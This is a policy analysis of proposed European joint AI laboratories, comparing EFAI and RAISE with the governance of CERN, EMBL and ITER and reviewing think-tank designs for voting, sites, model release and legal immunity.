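Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that EFAI is expected to begin operating in the second quarter of 2027. That leaves four to seven months to create the EDIC, and probably also to choose a director and hire the first researchers. Early press reports focused on reducing Europe's dependence on American and Chinese technology. The founders emphasize what comes after large language models, which suggests that Europe would try to find a new approach early instead of paying to copy the current one. Telecompaper's description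 of EFAI as a laboratory for frontier models sounds more like an attempt to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Looking for a new approach is a reasonable bet for a laboratory with €1 billion, although the leading companies are doing the same and have much more compute for testing.

At the same summit, eight companies made a separate pledge that is easy to confuse with EFAI. *European AI initiative aims to narrow the technology gap with China* (Kitson, 2026) lists the companies as Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. They have drawn up eight industrial projects and plan to develop them further over the coming months. The summit also backed a privately funded centre that would design chips for robots, cars, aircraft and defence, with the first designs due by 2028. *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the companies' projects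 could bring the economy an estimated benefit of up to €150 billion a year. The companies had no final funding plan, and none of the money belongs to EFAI.

### How much do they resemble CERN?

CAIRNE, formerly CLAIRE, has identified six attributes that it believes made CERN successful. Hoos and Irgens, who lead its board, listed them when they accused the Commission of using CERN's name for schemes that do not follow CERN's model.

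They put CERN's legal status first. States created CERN by treaty as an intergovernmental organisation, which gives it political legitimacy and financial stability. It is independent of companies, of any single country and of bodies like the Commission, and it accepts only public funding to protect that independence. Each member state sends a scientist and a political representative to its council. Its funding is large and, because the treaty binds the members, steady enough for projects that last decades. CERN also concentrates people, money and equipment in one place. Scientists from all over Europe work there for a time, then take what they have learned back to their universities and companies.

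The charge against the Commission concerns the gigafactories and the grants for AI in science. Hoos and Irgens do not discuss EFAI. The assessment below applies their six attributes to both RAISE and EFAI.

| Attribute of CERN | RAISE | EFAI |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental organisation created by treaty | No: a Commission programme | Partly: member states will run it, but under EU law |
| Independent, with public money only | No: the Commission directs it and companies donate | No: most of the cash is private |
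| A scientist and a political delegate from each member | No: scientists only advise | Undecided |
| Large, stable, long-term funding | No: a small pilot | Partly: about €1 billion, with pledges for five years |
| One physical centre | No, by choice | Partly: one laboratory, with computing time on national machines |
| Scientists visit and return home | Partly: a doctoral network and shared projects | Undecided |

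Hoos and Irgens are therefore right about RAISE. It may be a useful grant programme, but it has almost nothing in common with CERN beyond a focus on science and partners in many countries. EFAI is closer to CERN, mostly because several governments are founding a single organisation. It is also close to what Hoos and Irgens call for, which is a coalition of member states and like-minded countries that acts without waiting for the Commission.

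Not all six attributes are equally important for AI, though. CAIRNE drew up the list to support its plan for a single research centre, which probably explains why it includes physical concentration. In 2018 the same group preferred a network around a hub. EMBL is an intergovernmental organisation that biologists value highly, although it has several sites. An accelerator has to be in one place, but researchers can use a cluster of chips from anywhere with a good connection.

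Maria Cristina Russo, a director in the Commission's research department, made the case for a distributed body at the Copenhagen summit. She said RAISE would connect existing scientists ("connecting the dots") and would not create a new physical institute. It would, she said, give a biologist in Copenhagen, a climate scientist in Warsaw and a humanities scholar in Rome access to large-scale AI. She also argued that Europe could get ahead of the United States and China in using AI for science, because both are strong in AI but have no dedicated strategy for applying it there.

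Her argument is convincing for most specialised tools. The people who understand protein data already work in biology institutes, and moving them to a new campus would separate them from their experiments. A network can also start sooner because it needs no new site or building. It works less well for a single large model, which needs a team of engineers who deal with the same failures every day and control many chips for months. Thirty-three institutions could share that work, but it would be slow, and each would have good reasons to put its own projects first. Science|Business does not indicate that the Commission compared the results of a network with those of a central laboratory before choosing, and the €107 million budget would have paid for a small laboratory at most.

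Private money is a harder question than CAIRNE's list suggests. CERN announced in December 2025 that private donors had pledged €860 million towards its proposed next collider, so it no longer fits the rule perfectly. Those donors do not sell accelerators, whereas AMD sells AI chips and would benefit if a leading laboratory wrote its software for them. Schwarz Digits wants to run a gigafactory and could one day sell computing time to EFAI. These interests are a reason to keep the donors out of decisions about what equipment to buy and which research to publish, but they do not make the companies bad partners. Without them, EFAI would have had to start with about a fifth of the money or wait for governments to find the rest.

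The short funding period may do more damage than the private money. An experienced researcher deciding whether to leave a well-paid job will notice that the pledges end after five years, around 2031 or 2032. CERN has long-term support from its members, which makes decade-long projects easier to plan. Five years is a long time in AI, and a fixed term lets governments close a laboratory that fails. But EFAI's founders say they want research that is too slow for venture capital, and venture capital funds commonly last about ten years, twice as long as the pledges.

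EFAI's founders can still fix some of this while they write the statutes. They could give each country a scientific delegate with a vote, as CERN does, and require the donors to leave the room when the assembly discusses their products. Neither change needs a treaty. Stable funding is harder to secure, since no statute can force a future parliament to pay, and the seven governments have so far only planned to contribute computing time.

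## How do CERN, EMBL and ITER work?

A council of governments makes the final decisions at CERN, EMBL and ITER. The three organisations differ in how those governments vote, who employs the scientists and who supplies the equipment. Most advocates of a joint AI laboratory have CERN's rules in mind. CERN's founders took almost five years to get from a first public proposal to a permanent organisation, and some of their choices are easier to understand given what European and American governments wanted from physics after the Second World War.

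### How CERN began

In *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*, the physicist Lew Kowarski (1961) traces the laboratory to two groups. Physicists wanted particle accelerators that no single European country would pay for, and politicians wanted a joint project that would make European unity visible. Some of them had met through a United Nations commission on atomic energy, where scientists serving as technical advisers learned to work with diplomats.

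In December 1949, at a cultural conference in Lausanne, the head of France's atomic energy commission, Raoul Dautry, read out a message from the Nobel laureate Louis de Broglie that proposed an international laboratory with more money than any national one. De Broglie did not mention nuclear physics, though Dautry did in his own speech.

The American physicist Isidor Rabi, another Nobel laureate, gave the idea official backing in June 1950. As a US delegate to a UNESCO conference in Florence, he put forward a resolution that authorised the UN agency to help create regional laboratories in fields where one country's effort would not be enough. The resolution named no field, but according to the historian John Krige's *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN* (2004), Rabi suggested physics, biology and computing, and wanted to begin with accelerators.

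Pierre Auger, who ran UNESCO's natural science department, now had permission to act but hardly any money. Italy, France and Belgium pledged about $10,000 between them. Unusually, Auger chose his own expert advisers instead of asking governments to send representatives. In 1951 the advisers recommended two machines: an accelerator second to none in the world, and a smaller, conventional one that could start work sooner. They also suggested setting up a provisional organisation to draw up the plans, and estimated that it would need at most $250,000 and 18 months. Eleven governments signed the agreement in February 1952. Enough of them ratified it within three months because, as Kowarski explains, it committed them to little.

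Some experts wanted to build CERN around an existing institute, and the obvious candidate was Niels Bohr's in Copenhagen. According to Klaus Rasmussen's *Det danske engagement i CERN 1950-70*, the Danes got neither the form of cooperation they wanted nor the laboratory itself, but CERN's theory group did work at Bohr's institute from 1952 to 1957. Advocates of a CERN for AI disagree today in much the same way about whether to link existing institutes or build a new one.

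The provisional council chose Geneva as CERN's site at a meeting in Amsterdam in October 1952. Nikhef's *CERN* (2024), a history by the Dutch institute for particle physics, describes four days of bargaining over Copenhagen, Arnhem, Geneva and Longjumeau, near Paris. All four met the technical requirements. Denmark withdrew first, partly because delegates thought Copenhagen was too remote and too much under Niels Bohr's influence, and France dropped out because many countries wanted a smaller host country. The Dutch then gave up Arnhem because their delegate feared that the French would walk out if the argument went on, and the minutes record a unanimous decision for Geneva.

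Some people in Geneva worried about safety and Swiss neutrality, and the local Communist party campaigned against the laboratory. According to CERN's *Where to build?*, voters approved it in a June 1953 referendum by 16,539 votes to 7,332, a majority of 69%.

Twelve states signed the permanent Convention that summer. It could come into force only after ratification by seven of them, including Switzerland, that together accounted for at least three-quarters of the contributions. This took until September 1954. By then the provisional organisation had 120 staff, and builders had been digging at the site for four months. If the ratifications had failed, most of that work would have been wasted. Kowarski attributes the head start partly to the small first commitment and partly to the size of the planned machine, which attracted people more than a vague wish for cooperation would have. An AI laboratory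 would have even more reason to start work before ratification, because AI models change so much in five years.

### Why the United States helped

CERN's *Our History* credits "a small number of visionary scientists" who wanted to unite Europe and stop its physicists leaving for America. CERN's *Origins* lists five of the pioneers, all of whom worked in Europe: Dautry, Auger, Kowarski, Bohr and the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi. Krige examines the US government's role and finds that the State Department had authorised Rabi's resolution and had several reasons to like it.

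The most important reason was West Germany. The United States wanted to rebuild the country as a barrier against communism, but within European institutions that would limit its freedom to rearm. Rabi named West Germany as a possible member before it had joined UNESCO. He also opposed giving the laboratory a nuclear reactor, although his American model had one. Reactors were a source of military and commercial rivalry. Krige also points out in *The “Problem of Evil” and Postwar Scientific Cooperation in Europe* that the occupation laws kept German scientists away from reactors, so a laboratory with one could not have included Germany.

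Krige adds that American science depended on basic research from Europe. President Truman had just backed the hydrogen bomb, and the physicist Edward Teller wanted at least a quarter of American physicists to do war work, so it suited the United States for Europeans to keep studying particles. A laboratory where everyone talked freely would also let visiting Americans find out what their foreign colleagues could do.

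Herwig Schopper, a former Director-General of CERN, thought this gave Rabi too much weight. In *Cern’s Early History Revisited* (2005), he argued that Rabi's resolution mostly summed up what European physicists and the Swiss writer Denis de Rougemont had already proposed. Krige (2005) replied under the same title that he had set out to explain American policy, not to share out the credit. The two accounts are compatible, because the Europeans had the plans but also needed a sign that Washington would not obstruct them, which Rabi gave them.

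Konrad Seifert, who wants to help create a CERN for AI, goes further than either. He says that de Broglie did little beyond lending his name, and that Amaldi did most of the work. He also says that the United States acted through intermediaries so that the French would regard the laboratory as their own, and may have delayed French nuclear weapons by two to ten years. Seifert calls his account "~propaganda" and bases it on 20 hours of research and his own intuitions.

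Other sources support parts of this account. Kowarski also describes Amaldi as the person who held together groups scattered across Europe, and Krige supports the points about Germany and the reactor. The claimed delay to the French bomb looks like a guess. A joint laboratory without a reactor did not stop France from running its own reactors, and France tested a bomb in 1960.

Founding CERN also took a lot of tact. Bohr was angry about the German physicist Werner Heisenberg's visit to him in occupied Copenhagen in 1941, and later drafted several letters saying so but never sent them. The two men worked together on CERN's early committees, and Krige argues that such silences, along with unspoken arrangements to limit German influence, made the cooperation possible.

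Atomic energy made governments willing to spend money but also made them secretive, a problem that AI shares. Choosing particle physics for CERN solved it. Kowarski describes particle physics as a close but distinct neighbour of atomic energy, which benefited from the enthusiasm but was far enough from bombs and power stations to avoid the rivalry. Shells and Pebbles' *CERN* (2025), an essay by a historian of science, gives the same explanation. Scientific AI could have a similar relationship to frontier AI. The comparison is weaker for equipment, because CERN's accelerators had little direct military use, whereas chips that train a model of proteins can also train a chatbot.

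### How CERN's Council decides

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), each member state has one vote on the Council, so Germany and Estonia have equal voting power. A state may send two delegates, and the political delegate and the scientist have to agree on how to cast its vote.

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority of the states present and voting, and the budget needs two-thirds of them. For larger matters the Convention requires two-thirds of all member states, so staying away has the same effect as voting against. With 25 members, the Council needs 17 votes to start or redefine a research programme, appoint or dismiss the Director-General, or set the scale of contributions. Admitting a new member requires a unanimous vote, and amending the Convention requires every member's written acceptance.

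No single government can block a budget or a new accelerator at CERN. Members have to join only one part of the basic programme and pay only for what they join, so a government can usually stay out of a programme it dislikes. It normally has no vote on the details of the parts it hasn't joined. A state also loses its vote if it owes more than its contributions for the current year and the year before, unless the Council excuses it. Any member can leave by giving notice, and the withdrawal takes effect at the end of the following financial year.

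CERN's Convention lets two-thirds of the members choose a Director-General, but the provisional Council considered unanimity essential, according to Kowarski in *CERN's First Director-General, 1954-1955*. In October 1953 almost every state wanted Cornelis Bakker, the Dutch physicist in charge of the smaller accelerator. West Germany, represented by Heisenberg, objected, and the Council dropped the matter.

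Felix Bloch of Stanford University accepted the post on the understanding that a strong deputy, probably Amaldi, would handle most of the administration. Amaldi did not become deputy. Bloch left after a year and Bakker replaced him. Kowarski thought Bloch's brief tenure did some good because he insisted that theorists work in Geneva beside the experimenters. Even so, one state's objection had delayed for almost two years an appointment that nearly all the others wanted.

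The Director-General runs the laboratory, represents it legally, draws up the budget and attends the Council without a vote. Neither the Director-General nor the staff may take instructions from any government. Every member state has a seat on the Finance Committee, which examines the budget before the Council votes on it. A Scientific Policy Committee of individual scientists advises the Council on the merit of proposed research.

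### The laboratory and its users

CERN provides the accelerators, but outside physicists design and build most of the detectors, the instruments that record what comes out of the collisions. The largest detector, ATLAS, is 46 metres long and weighs 7,000 tonnes. A collaboration of universities and institutes owns each project, and each participant signs an agreement with CERN that sets out the parts, money or staff it will provide. National research agencies pay for most of these contributions. The institutes elect a spokesperson to lead the collaboration. CERN decides which experiments get a place at an accelerator.

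CERN's staff are a minority of the people who do research there. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, counted about 2,500 employees and nearly 9,000 physicists from elsewhere. Nikhef, a typical participant, helps build and run three of the collider's four large experiments, and about half of its more than 200 researchers work on them. Many users come from non-member countries, including the United States.

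This division of labour could have left the poorer members paying for a machine that only the richer ones knew how to use. In CERN's early years, some countries could not form even one university group in nuclear physics. According to Shells and Pebbles, CERN trained their physicists and lent them instruments from the early 1960s. This gave the poorer members more for their contributions and gave the laboratory more capable users. A joint AI laboratory would face the same difficulty, since most of Europe's leading AI groups are in a few countries.

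CERN's computing is also spread out. Its designers realised in 1999 that they could not afford enough computers to analyse the collider's data, so they linked computing centres around the world into a grid. According to Johnson, American centres were due to handle about a quarter of the data.

### EMBL's sites and its nine-year rule

EMBL's founding agreement, which European states and Israel signed in Geneva in 1973, largely follows CERN's. Each member state can send two delegates to the council and has one vote. The council appoints a Director General, who proposes a scientific programme every five years. A committee of independent scientists reviews the work.

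EMBL's research is organised quite differently from CERN's, because biology has no equivalent of the collider. EMBL has four sites besides its main laboratory in Heidelberg and its database institute near Cambridge. Those in Hamburg and Grenoble are next to powerful X-ray sources, which biologists use to work out the structure of proteins. Researchers in Rome study how genes and nervous systems work, and those in Barcelona study tissues. Groups therefore work near the equipment they need, and several member states have a site of their own.

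Most EMBL scientists can stay for no more than nine years. Group leaders typically arrive early in their careers, get a five-year contract with one extension, and then have to find a job elsewhere. Many go to universities and institutes in the member states, so those states gain experienced scientists in return for funding EMBL. The turnover also lets EMBL move into new fields without closing old departments. This turnover would be a bigger problem for an AI laboratory that trains large models, because engineers who can keep thousands of chips running are scarce, and companies would be glad to hire them, even before their nine years were up.

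Anyone can use EMBL's databases for free, including companies and people outside the member states, but researchers have to apply for time on its instruments. EMBL also shows how a public laboratory can work with an AI company. Google DeepMind used its AlphaFold model to predict the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and EMBL publishes the predictions in a free database. EMBL brought the protein data, the curators and the trust of biologists to the partnership.

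### ITER's seven suppliers

ITER's members designed the organisation so that they would learn how to build a fusion machine as well as share its cost. The seven members signed its founding agreement in Paris in 2006. Each sends up to four representatives to the ITER Council. The most important decisions, such as choosing a Director-General or admitting a new member, must be unanimous. On other questions, the members try to reach a consensus. If they fail, they vote, with votes weighted by contribution. The European Union contributes the most, so its vote has the most weight.

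ITER has a central organisation of around a thousand people, which is responsible for the machine's overall design, its assembly and later the experiments. The organisation buys only a small part of the machine directly. Each member has a domestic agency that places contracts with the member's own industry and delivers the finished parts as an in-kind contribution. Europe's agency, Fusion for Energy, is in Barcelona.

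When the central organisation needs a part, it writes a specification and signs an agreement with a domestic agency. The agency then chooses a manufacturer, pays for the work, checks it and ships the part to France. Several members can share the work on one component. Korea makes four of the nine sections of the steel vessel that will contain the hot gas, and Europe makes the other five. The sections have to fit together to within millimetres. The Director-General is responsible for the finished machine but has no direct control over the agencies' budgets or suppliers.

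The arrangement gives all seven members experience of making difficult components, which they would need to build their own fusion power stations. The agreement also gives them equal access to the technical knowledge the project produces. Countries that want to learn how to train AI models might ask for something similar. A model is much harder to divide into parts than a reactor, although members could prepare separate datasets or build separate computing centres.

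An ITER member other than the European Union may withdraw after the agreement's first ten years, but it still owes its share of the construction costs. This rule is stricter than CERN's, which makes sense because if a member stopped work on a unique component, the others might have to wait years for a replacement.

### Which courts could stop a dangerous experiment?

Intergovernmental organisations usually have legal immunity, which means that national courts cannot try cases against them unless the organisations consent. Without immunity, the host country could use its courts and police to control a laboratory that belongs to all the members. CERN's Convention leaves the details to agreements with individual states. The agreements with Switzerland and France protect CERN from legal proceedings and bar the authorities from entering its premises or seizing its documents without permission.

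This mattered in 2008, when several people went to court to stop the Large Hadron Collider from starting. They feared that it would create microscopic black holes that might grow and swallow the Earth. Physicists had strong reasons to think it was safe, mainly that cosmic rays with more energy have been striking the Earth and other bodies for billions of years. No court ruled on whether it was safe. Johnson, an American law professor, followed the cases to find out whether any court could have.

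A Swiss court dismissed a claim because of CERN's immunity, and a French court would have had to do the same. A plaintiff in Germany instead sued the German government to make it use its CERN membership to stop CERN's collider from running at full power. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected the complaint in 2010. Even a victory would have affected only one of the 20 votes then on the CERN Council. The European Court of Human Rights rejected a request for emergency measures in a short e-mail without giving reasons.

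American courts looked more promising, because CERN had no immunity there. Two plaintiffs in Hawaii sued the US government for helping to fund the collider without an environmental assessment, but the judge ruled that American involvement was too slight for her court to have jurisdiction. Johnson thinks Illinois would have been a better choice. Fermilab, a government laboratory near Chicago, was part of CERN's computing grid, and he argues that this gave CERN enough business in the state for a court there to hear a case against it.

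That argument is weaker now than in 2009 because the Supreme Court has since made it harder to sue foreign defendants in American courts. A judge in Chicago also could not have switched off a machine in Geneva, though she could have inconvenienced CERN by ordering Fermilab to stop processing the data.

Private plaintiffs' only other option was arbitration. Switzerland requires CERN to provide some way of settling private disputes, and France requires arbitration for disputes that do not involve contracts. Nobody seems to have tried it by the time Johnson wrote, and he doubted it would help, because CERN controls the form the arbitration takes. The Council, whose members had paid for the collider, was therefore the only body that could reliably have stopped the experiment.

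An AI laboratory with CERN's status would have the same immunity. If one of its employees told a court in the host country that a training run was dangerous, the judge could not stop the run or demand the records. Johnson lists artificially intelligent machines among the technologies that might one day lead to a real doomsday case in court. Even without immunity, he argues, judges could not check advanced physics themselves, and nearly all the experts able to check it have careers that depend on the field. He suggests that judges examine the reliability of the people and institutions behind a safety claim, including their possible biases. AI would pose the same problem, because many of the people best able to judge a laboratory's models would work for it or for a competitor.

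Founders can limit this immunity, however. ITER is also immune from most legal proceedings, but its founding agreement requires it to obey French law on nuclear safety, public health and the environment. In January 2022 the French nuclear regulator enforced this requirement by stopping ITER from welding the sections of its vessel together until it answered questions about radiation shielding and other matters. CERN's arrangement is milder. Under a 2010 agreement, French and Swiss authorities oversee its radiation safety jointly with the laboratory.

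A treaty for an AI laboratory could include a clause like ITER's and give a named regulator the right to enter, inspect and halt work. A general promise to obey the host country's AI law would achieve much less. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research.

EFAI, the new seven-country laboratory, would be easier to take to court, because an EDIC has no immunity of this kind and the national computers EFAI is to use remain subject to national courts. Its founders therefore need a special safety clause less, but they would still need a law that a court could apply to dangerous research.

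### The three organisations compared

| | CERN | EMBL | ITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | One vote per state; the largest decisions need two-thirds of all members | One vote per state | Unanimity on the most important matters; otherwise consensus, or votes weighted by contribution |
| Staffing | Permanent and fixed-term employees, far outnumbered by visiting users | Mostly fixed-term, with a limit of nine years | A central team, plus separate staff at seven domestic agencies |
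| Sites | One main site across the Swiss-French border; computing in many countries | Six sites in five countries | One site in France; factories in all the members' territories |
| Who owns the equipment | CERN owns the accelerators; outside institutes provide most of the detectors | EMBL owns most of its instruments; partners run the X-ray sources | The central organisation, once the members have delivered the parts |
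| Who may use the results | Everyone, since CERN must publish them; the collaborations analyse their own data first | Everyone, through free databases and publications | All members have equal access to the technical knowledge; scientists publish their findings |

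## How would a joint AI laboratory be governed?

Think tanks and policy researchers have produced the most detailed designs for a joint AI laboratory. Most of these designs are for general-purpose AI, often deliberately. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), for example, complained that earlier proposals "focused narrowly on AI usage in science and academia" and called for something much bolder. The founders of a laboratory confined to science could still borrow from these designs, because they too would have to decide who votes and who may use the results.

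### CFG's blueprint

The fullest design is *Building CERN for AI* (2025), by Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues at CFG. They propose a European-led laboratory to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI, with a budget of €30–35 billion for its first three years. They chose general-purpose AI because it increasingly matches specialised models at tasks such as diagnosing diseases and finding software bugs. They would also allow work on specialised scientific models like AlphaFold, and one of their example programmes would train a large model to predict the properties of new materials. They would reserve at least a quarter of the laboratory's compute and staff spending for fundamental research, such as working out what happens inside a neural network, because they think money would otherwise shift towards quick applications.

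The research structure comes from ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA, which gives the director of each programme unusual freedom. CFG's programme directors would likewise award grants, set challenges and choose partners with very little paperwork. They could also change course more easily than researchers on Horizon Europe projects can. A new director would first spend three months working with a panel of independent experts to refine a plan, including its measures of success and review dates. If the panel recommended the programme and the laboratory's leaders agreed, it would run for five to seven years. Many programmes would fail, but Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that the laboratory would still be worthwhile if only about 10% met their goals, provided that those few had a large enough effect.

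Most programmes would work through universities and companies across Europe. Others would have their own teams inside the laboratory because the work is sensitive or needs long, close cooperation, as training a large model does. The leaders would assign each programme to a lower or upper security tier. Research on AI for cyber defence, for example, might belong in the upper tier because attackers could use the same methods. Upper-tier programmes would nearly always stay in-house and have very few outside partners.

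A Member Representative Board, with one political representative from each country, would have final control. Each country's voting weight would depend partly on how much it pays, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The board would appoint the Executive Director and approve important decisions about scaling up or releasing models. Unlike CERN's Council, it would have no scientific delegates. Petropoulos and colleagues argue that AI is already so political that a neutral-looking board would lead governments to exert influence behind the scenes.

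Two boards of independent experts would advise the politicians. The Mission Alignment Board would check whether the laboratory was keeping to its purpose and publish parts of its audits. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on releasing models and check that staff followed the safety rules. Neither could overrule the Executive Director or the governments. Members of the Mission Alignment Board would propose their own successors, subject to the governments' approval. This would preserve experience but might fill the board with people who think alike.

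The rules for releasing models would become stricter as the models became more capable. At first the laboratory would publish most models so that anyone could build on them. If a model was too dangerous to publish, the laboratory would license its weights to approved companies, which would provide research funding in return and sell products based on the model. For the most dangerous models, the laboratory would keep the weights and run the models on its own computers to answer users' requests.

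Countries could join at two levels. Full members would have votes and access to the most sensitive models, while partial members would pay less and take part only in lower-security work. Petropoulos and colleagues want Britain, Switzerland and Canada among the founders. Later decisions about expansion could require a supermajority of both the founders and all full members, to protect the original mission. The laboratory would also have procedures for suspending a member's vote or expelling a country that passed on restricted technology.

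Petropoulos and colleagues recommend setting up the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, a legal form the EU uses for research partnerships between governments and companies. One Joint Undertaking, EuroHPC, began work ten months after the European Commission proposed it, much sooner than a treaty organisation could. But EuroHPC missed its recruitment target and had only 36 staff at the end of 2023. Petropoulos and colleagues attribute this partly to restrictive employment rules that EuroHPC chose for itself, so they want the new laboratory to be free to pay competitive salaries.

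### Four other designs

In *A Joint International AI Lab*, Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) of the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, examine how countries could develop highly advanced AI together instead of each running its own "Manhattan Project". They are more concerned with danger than with Europe's economy, and they would run the laboratory like a Biosafety Level 4 laboratory, where scientists handle viruses like Ebola. The AI laboratory would need ways to stop leaks and plans for responding to a global security threat. The comparison is useful for staff vetting and emergency drills, but less useful for physical containment, because a model's weights, unlike a virus, can be copied over a network.

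Chatham House suggests modelling the governance of its proposed safety laboratory on CERN's Council, because a company would find it hard to capture a body with so many member states. It also warns that the laboratory itself might prove too expensive, too cumbersome or unnecessary.

Brundage wants his coalition of companies and countries to work in a fixed order, although the steps would overlap in practice. The members would first build chips and data centres so secure that even a hostile government could not steal a model. Then they would work together on safety and agree, with advice from the public, how much risk to accept. They would pool their compute and technical secrets to build much more capable AI only after that.

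The other design is a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading AI companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares it to the F-35 fighter jet programme, which the United States leads and allies join at one of three levels. A country's level depends on how much it pays, and affects how early it gets the jets and which contracts its companies can bid for. Belfield's partnership would train frontier models in stages, starting with a pilot project, so governments could see results before paying for a larger cluster. He admits that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

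### One site or many?

Belfield would put the computing clusters in the United States, where US security agencies would guard them. A single site is easier to protect, and it makes it easier to convince other countries that the laboratory has no secret training run. Training can also be slower when it is spread over distant data centres. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small language model took about twice as long to train that way. But the host country gains a lot of power over a laboratory that several governments have paid for, and the other members get fewer jobs and visiting researchers.

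*CERN for AI*, an earlier report for CFG by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, recommends a compromise, with one main site for researchers and between one and five separate computing centres. The computing centres could be built where electricity is cheap. Programmes run through universities would bring some of the research to other member countries. Brundage also accepts more than one site, as long as the members run a single project.

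Unless its members want one very large model, a laboratory for scientific AI has less reason to put everything in one place, because any of several ordinary data centres could train most specialised models.

### Equal or weighted votes?

If each country has one vote, small members have real influence and no large member can control the laboratory alone. But the countries that contribute most of the money can be outvoted on how to spend it, so they may contribute less or refuse to join. Weighting votes by contribution reassures the largest contributors but gives small countries less reason to join, because a few large members may be able to decide everything without them.

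Chatham House's template has equal votes, while CFG's board combines the two systems. Belfield expects the United States to reject both, because it might be outvoted or face deadlock. He thinks Washington would consult its allies and then decide itself. The allies could still threaten to leave, which would give them some influence because the Netherlands, Taiwan and others control essential parts of chip production.

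Suppose a laboratory has trained a model that predicts how molecules affect the human body. Drug companies could use it to rule out toxic compounds early, but someone designing a chemical weapon could use it to look for them. The laboratory's members are three large countries, which pay 70% of the budget, and seven small ones, which pay the other 30%. Publishing the model's weights requires two-thirds of the votes.

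Large countries might favour publishing because they have big drug companies, or oppose it because their security services are worried. The table gives the share of votes in favour of publishing when only one of the two groups supports it. In the last column, half the votes are shared equally and half depend on contributions. Petropoulos and colleagues do not give a formula for their mixed system, so this is only one possible version.

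| Who wants to publish the model | Equal votes | Votes by contribution | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the three large countries | 30%: withheld | 70%: published | 50%: withheld |
| Only the seven small countries | 70%: published | 30%: withheld | 50%: withheld |

Equal voting would let small countries publish a model that large ones consider dangerous, and weighted voting would give large countries the same power over small ones. The mixed system prevents both, because neither group can reach two-thirds without votes from the other. In Belfield's partnership, the United States would consult its allies and then decide whether to publish.

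The default is as important as the voting weights. If the rule were to publish unless two-thirds voted against it, the mixed system would publish the model in both cases. Withholding is the better default for a model like this, because the laboratory can publish it later but cannot recall downloaded copies. The members could also compromise by keeping the model's weights private and letting vetted drug researchers send requests to the model. Both groups might accept that more readily than a vote between publishing and secrecy.

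Brundage also points out that a country or company with a secret AI project could use its vote to delay the joint laboratory while its own project caught up. He suggests giving some decisions to randomly chosen people who have no stake in a rival project. They would be harder to accuse of self-interest but would need good independent advice to judge technical questions.

### A strong director or a strong council?

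Petropoulos and colleagues want governments to set the strategy and leave daily decisions to the Executive Director, as at the European Space Agency. They worry that governments would otherwise steer money to their own industries. They also criticise public bodies that audit small expenses in detail but never explain why they started a programme. The Executive Director would choose the other senior managers but would need the governments' permission to add a layer of management. This should let the laboratory move quickly, which is an advantage in AI.

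The governments might learn of a problem too late, though. CFG's board would receive a report every three months, and a large training run can start and get far along between reports. Petropoulos and colleagues partly address this with a plan, written in advance, to impose extra checks once models reach certain capabilities. The plan might require more people to approve a release or all staff to have security clearance. It would work only if someone tested the models during training and told the board the results promptly.

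Brundage would require more people to approve a decision when the stakes are higher. He accepts that the laboratory could become a slow bureaucracy where governments agree only on uncontroversial matters. He therefore wants the founders to discuss in advance how they would close it if it failed.

Founders could avoid some of this conflict by letting the director stop any training run immediately but requiring the council's approval to start one above a certain level of risk. It makes sense to involve more people in decisions to start a run or release a model, even if they take longer to decide, because a mistake might be impossible to undo, while a mistaken pause wastes time and money.

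### Open or restricted results?

CERN has to publish its results, but none of the designs for general-purpose AI promises to publish every model. CIGI's design focuses on containment, and CFG's would become less open as models improve. Brundage would give everyone some access to the strongest AI, perhaps with a limit on use, and distribute weaker versions more freely. Belfield suggests either letting users in member countries send requests to a central model or transferring the weights to a licensed organisation in each country. He compares the second option to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to nuclear power stations. Inspectors would have to watch the licensed organisations, because any of them could copy the model or train it to do something dangerous.

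Publishing a model's weights lets scientists check one another's work and adapt the model to their own data without asking permission. It also keeps the model available if the laboratory closes. Restricting access makes misuse harder, but outsiders then have to rely more on what the laboratory tells them. Outside testing can also create a risk, because Chatham House notes that some evaluations require a copy of the model.

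A laboratory for scientific AI could decide field by field whether to publish its models. It could normally publish a model of fusion plasmas or distant galaxies and restrict one that predicts toxicity. CFG's general-purpose model would be harder to classify this way, because the same model would handle chemistry along with its other tasks.

### Members, suppliers or outsiders?

The designs differ most on the role of companies. Brundage would make them full participants, because they have many of the best engineers and know different technical secrets, so they could achieve more together. Belfield also wants companies inside the project and expects them to profit from it. He argues that buying them out would cost trillions of dollars and that governments need their willing help. In both designs, the public would benefit from the companies' experience, but the companies would have a say in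 a project that is partly meant to restrain them. Cooperation between competitors could also break antitrust law, so Brundage suspects that governments would have to give the companies special permission.

Petropoulos and colleagues would let companies advise the laboratory, pay for programmes and license its models, but not vote. A company that funded a programme might receive some of the rights to the resulting inventions. Governments would keep formal control, although large donors might still have informal influence, as they might at EFAI.

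Chatham House's safety laboratory would need companies to let it study their models. Some have promised to give selected researchers access, but these promises are voluntary. Governments could partly solve this problem by requiring companies to share information, as they already do in aviation. Chatham House also worries that the best safety researchers need to work close to the people who build the models, and a separate laboratory would move them further away.

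A science laboratory can usually treat companies as suppliers. It needs to buy chips and may want to license software, and it can do both without giving the sellers a vote. A company with rare data, such as a drug maker with records of failed compounds, might reasonably ask for more. The laboratory could give that company early access to the model trained on its data and still keep it out of decisions about publication.

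### Would it distract from a treaty?

Some critics consider a joint laboratory a distraction from a treaty with inspections, because they think AI safety suffers more from a lack of enforcement than from a lack of research. A minister who wants to appear active can announce a laboratory much more easily than a ban. These critics would first agree on what nobody may build, then create an agency to check compliance. Governments followed a similar order to protect the ozone layer, adopting a general convention in 1985 and specific limits on chemicals two years later.

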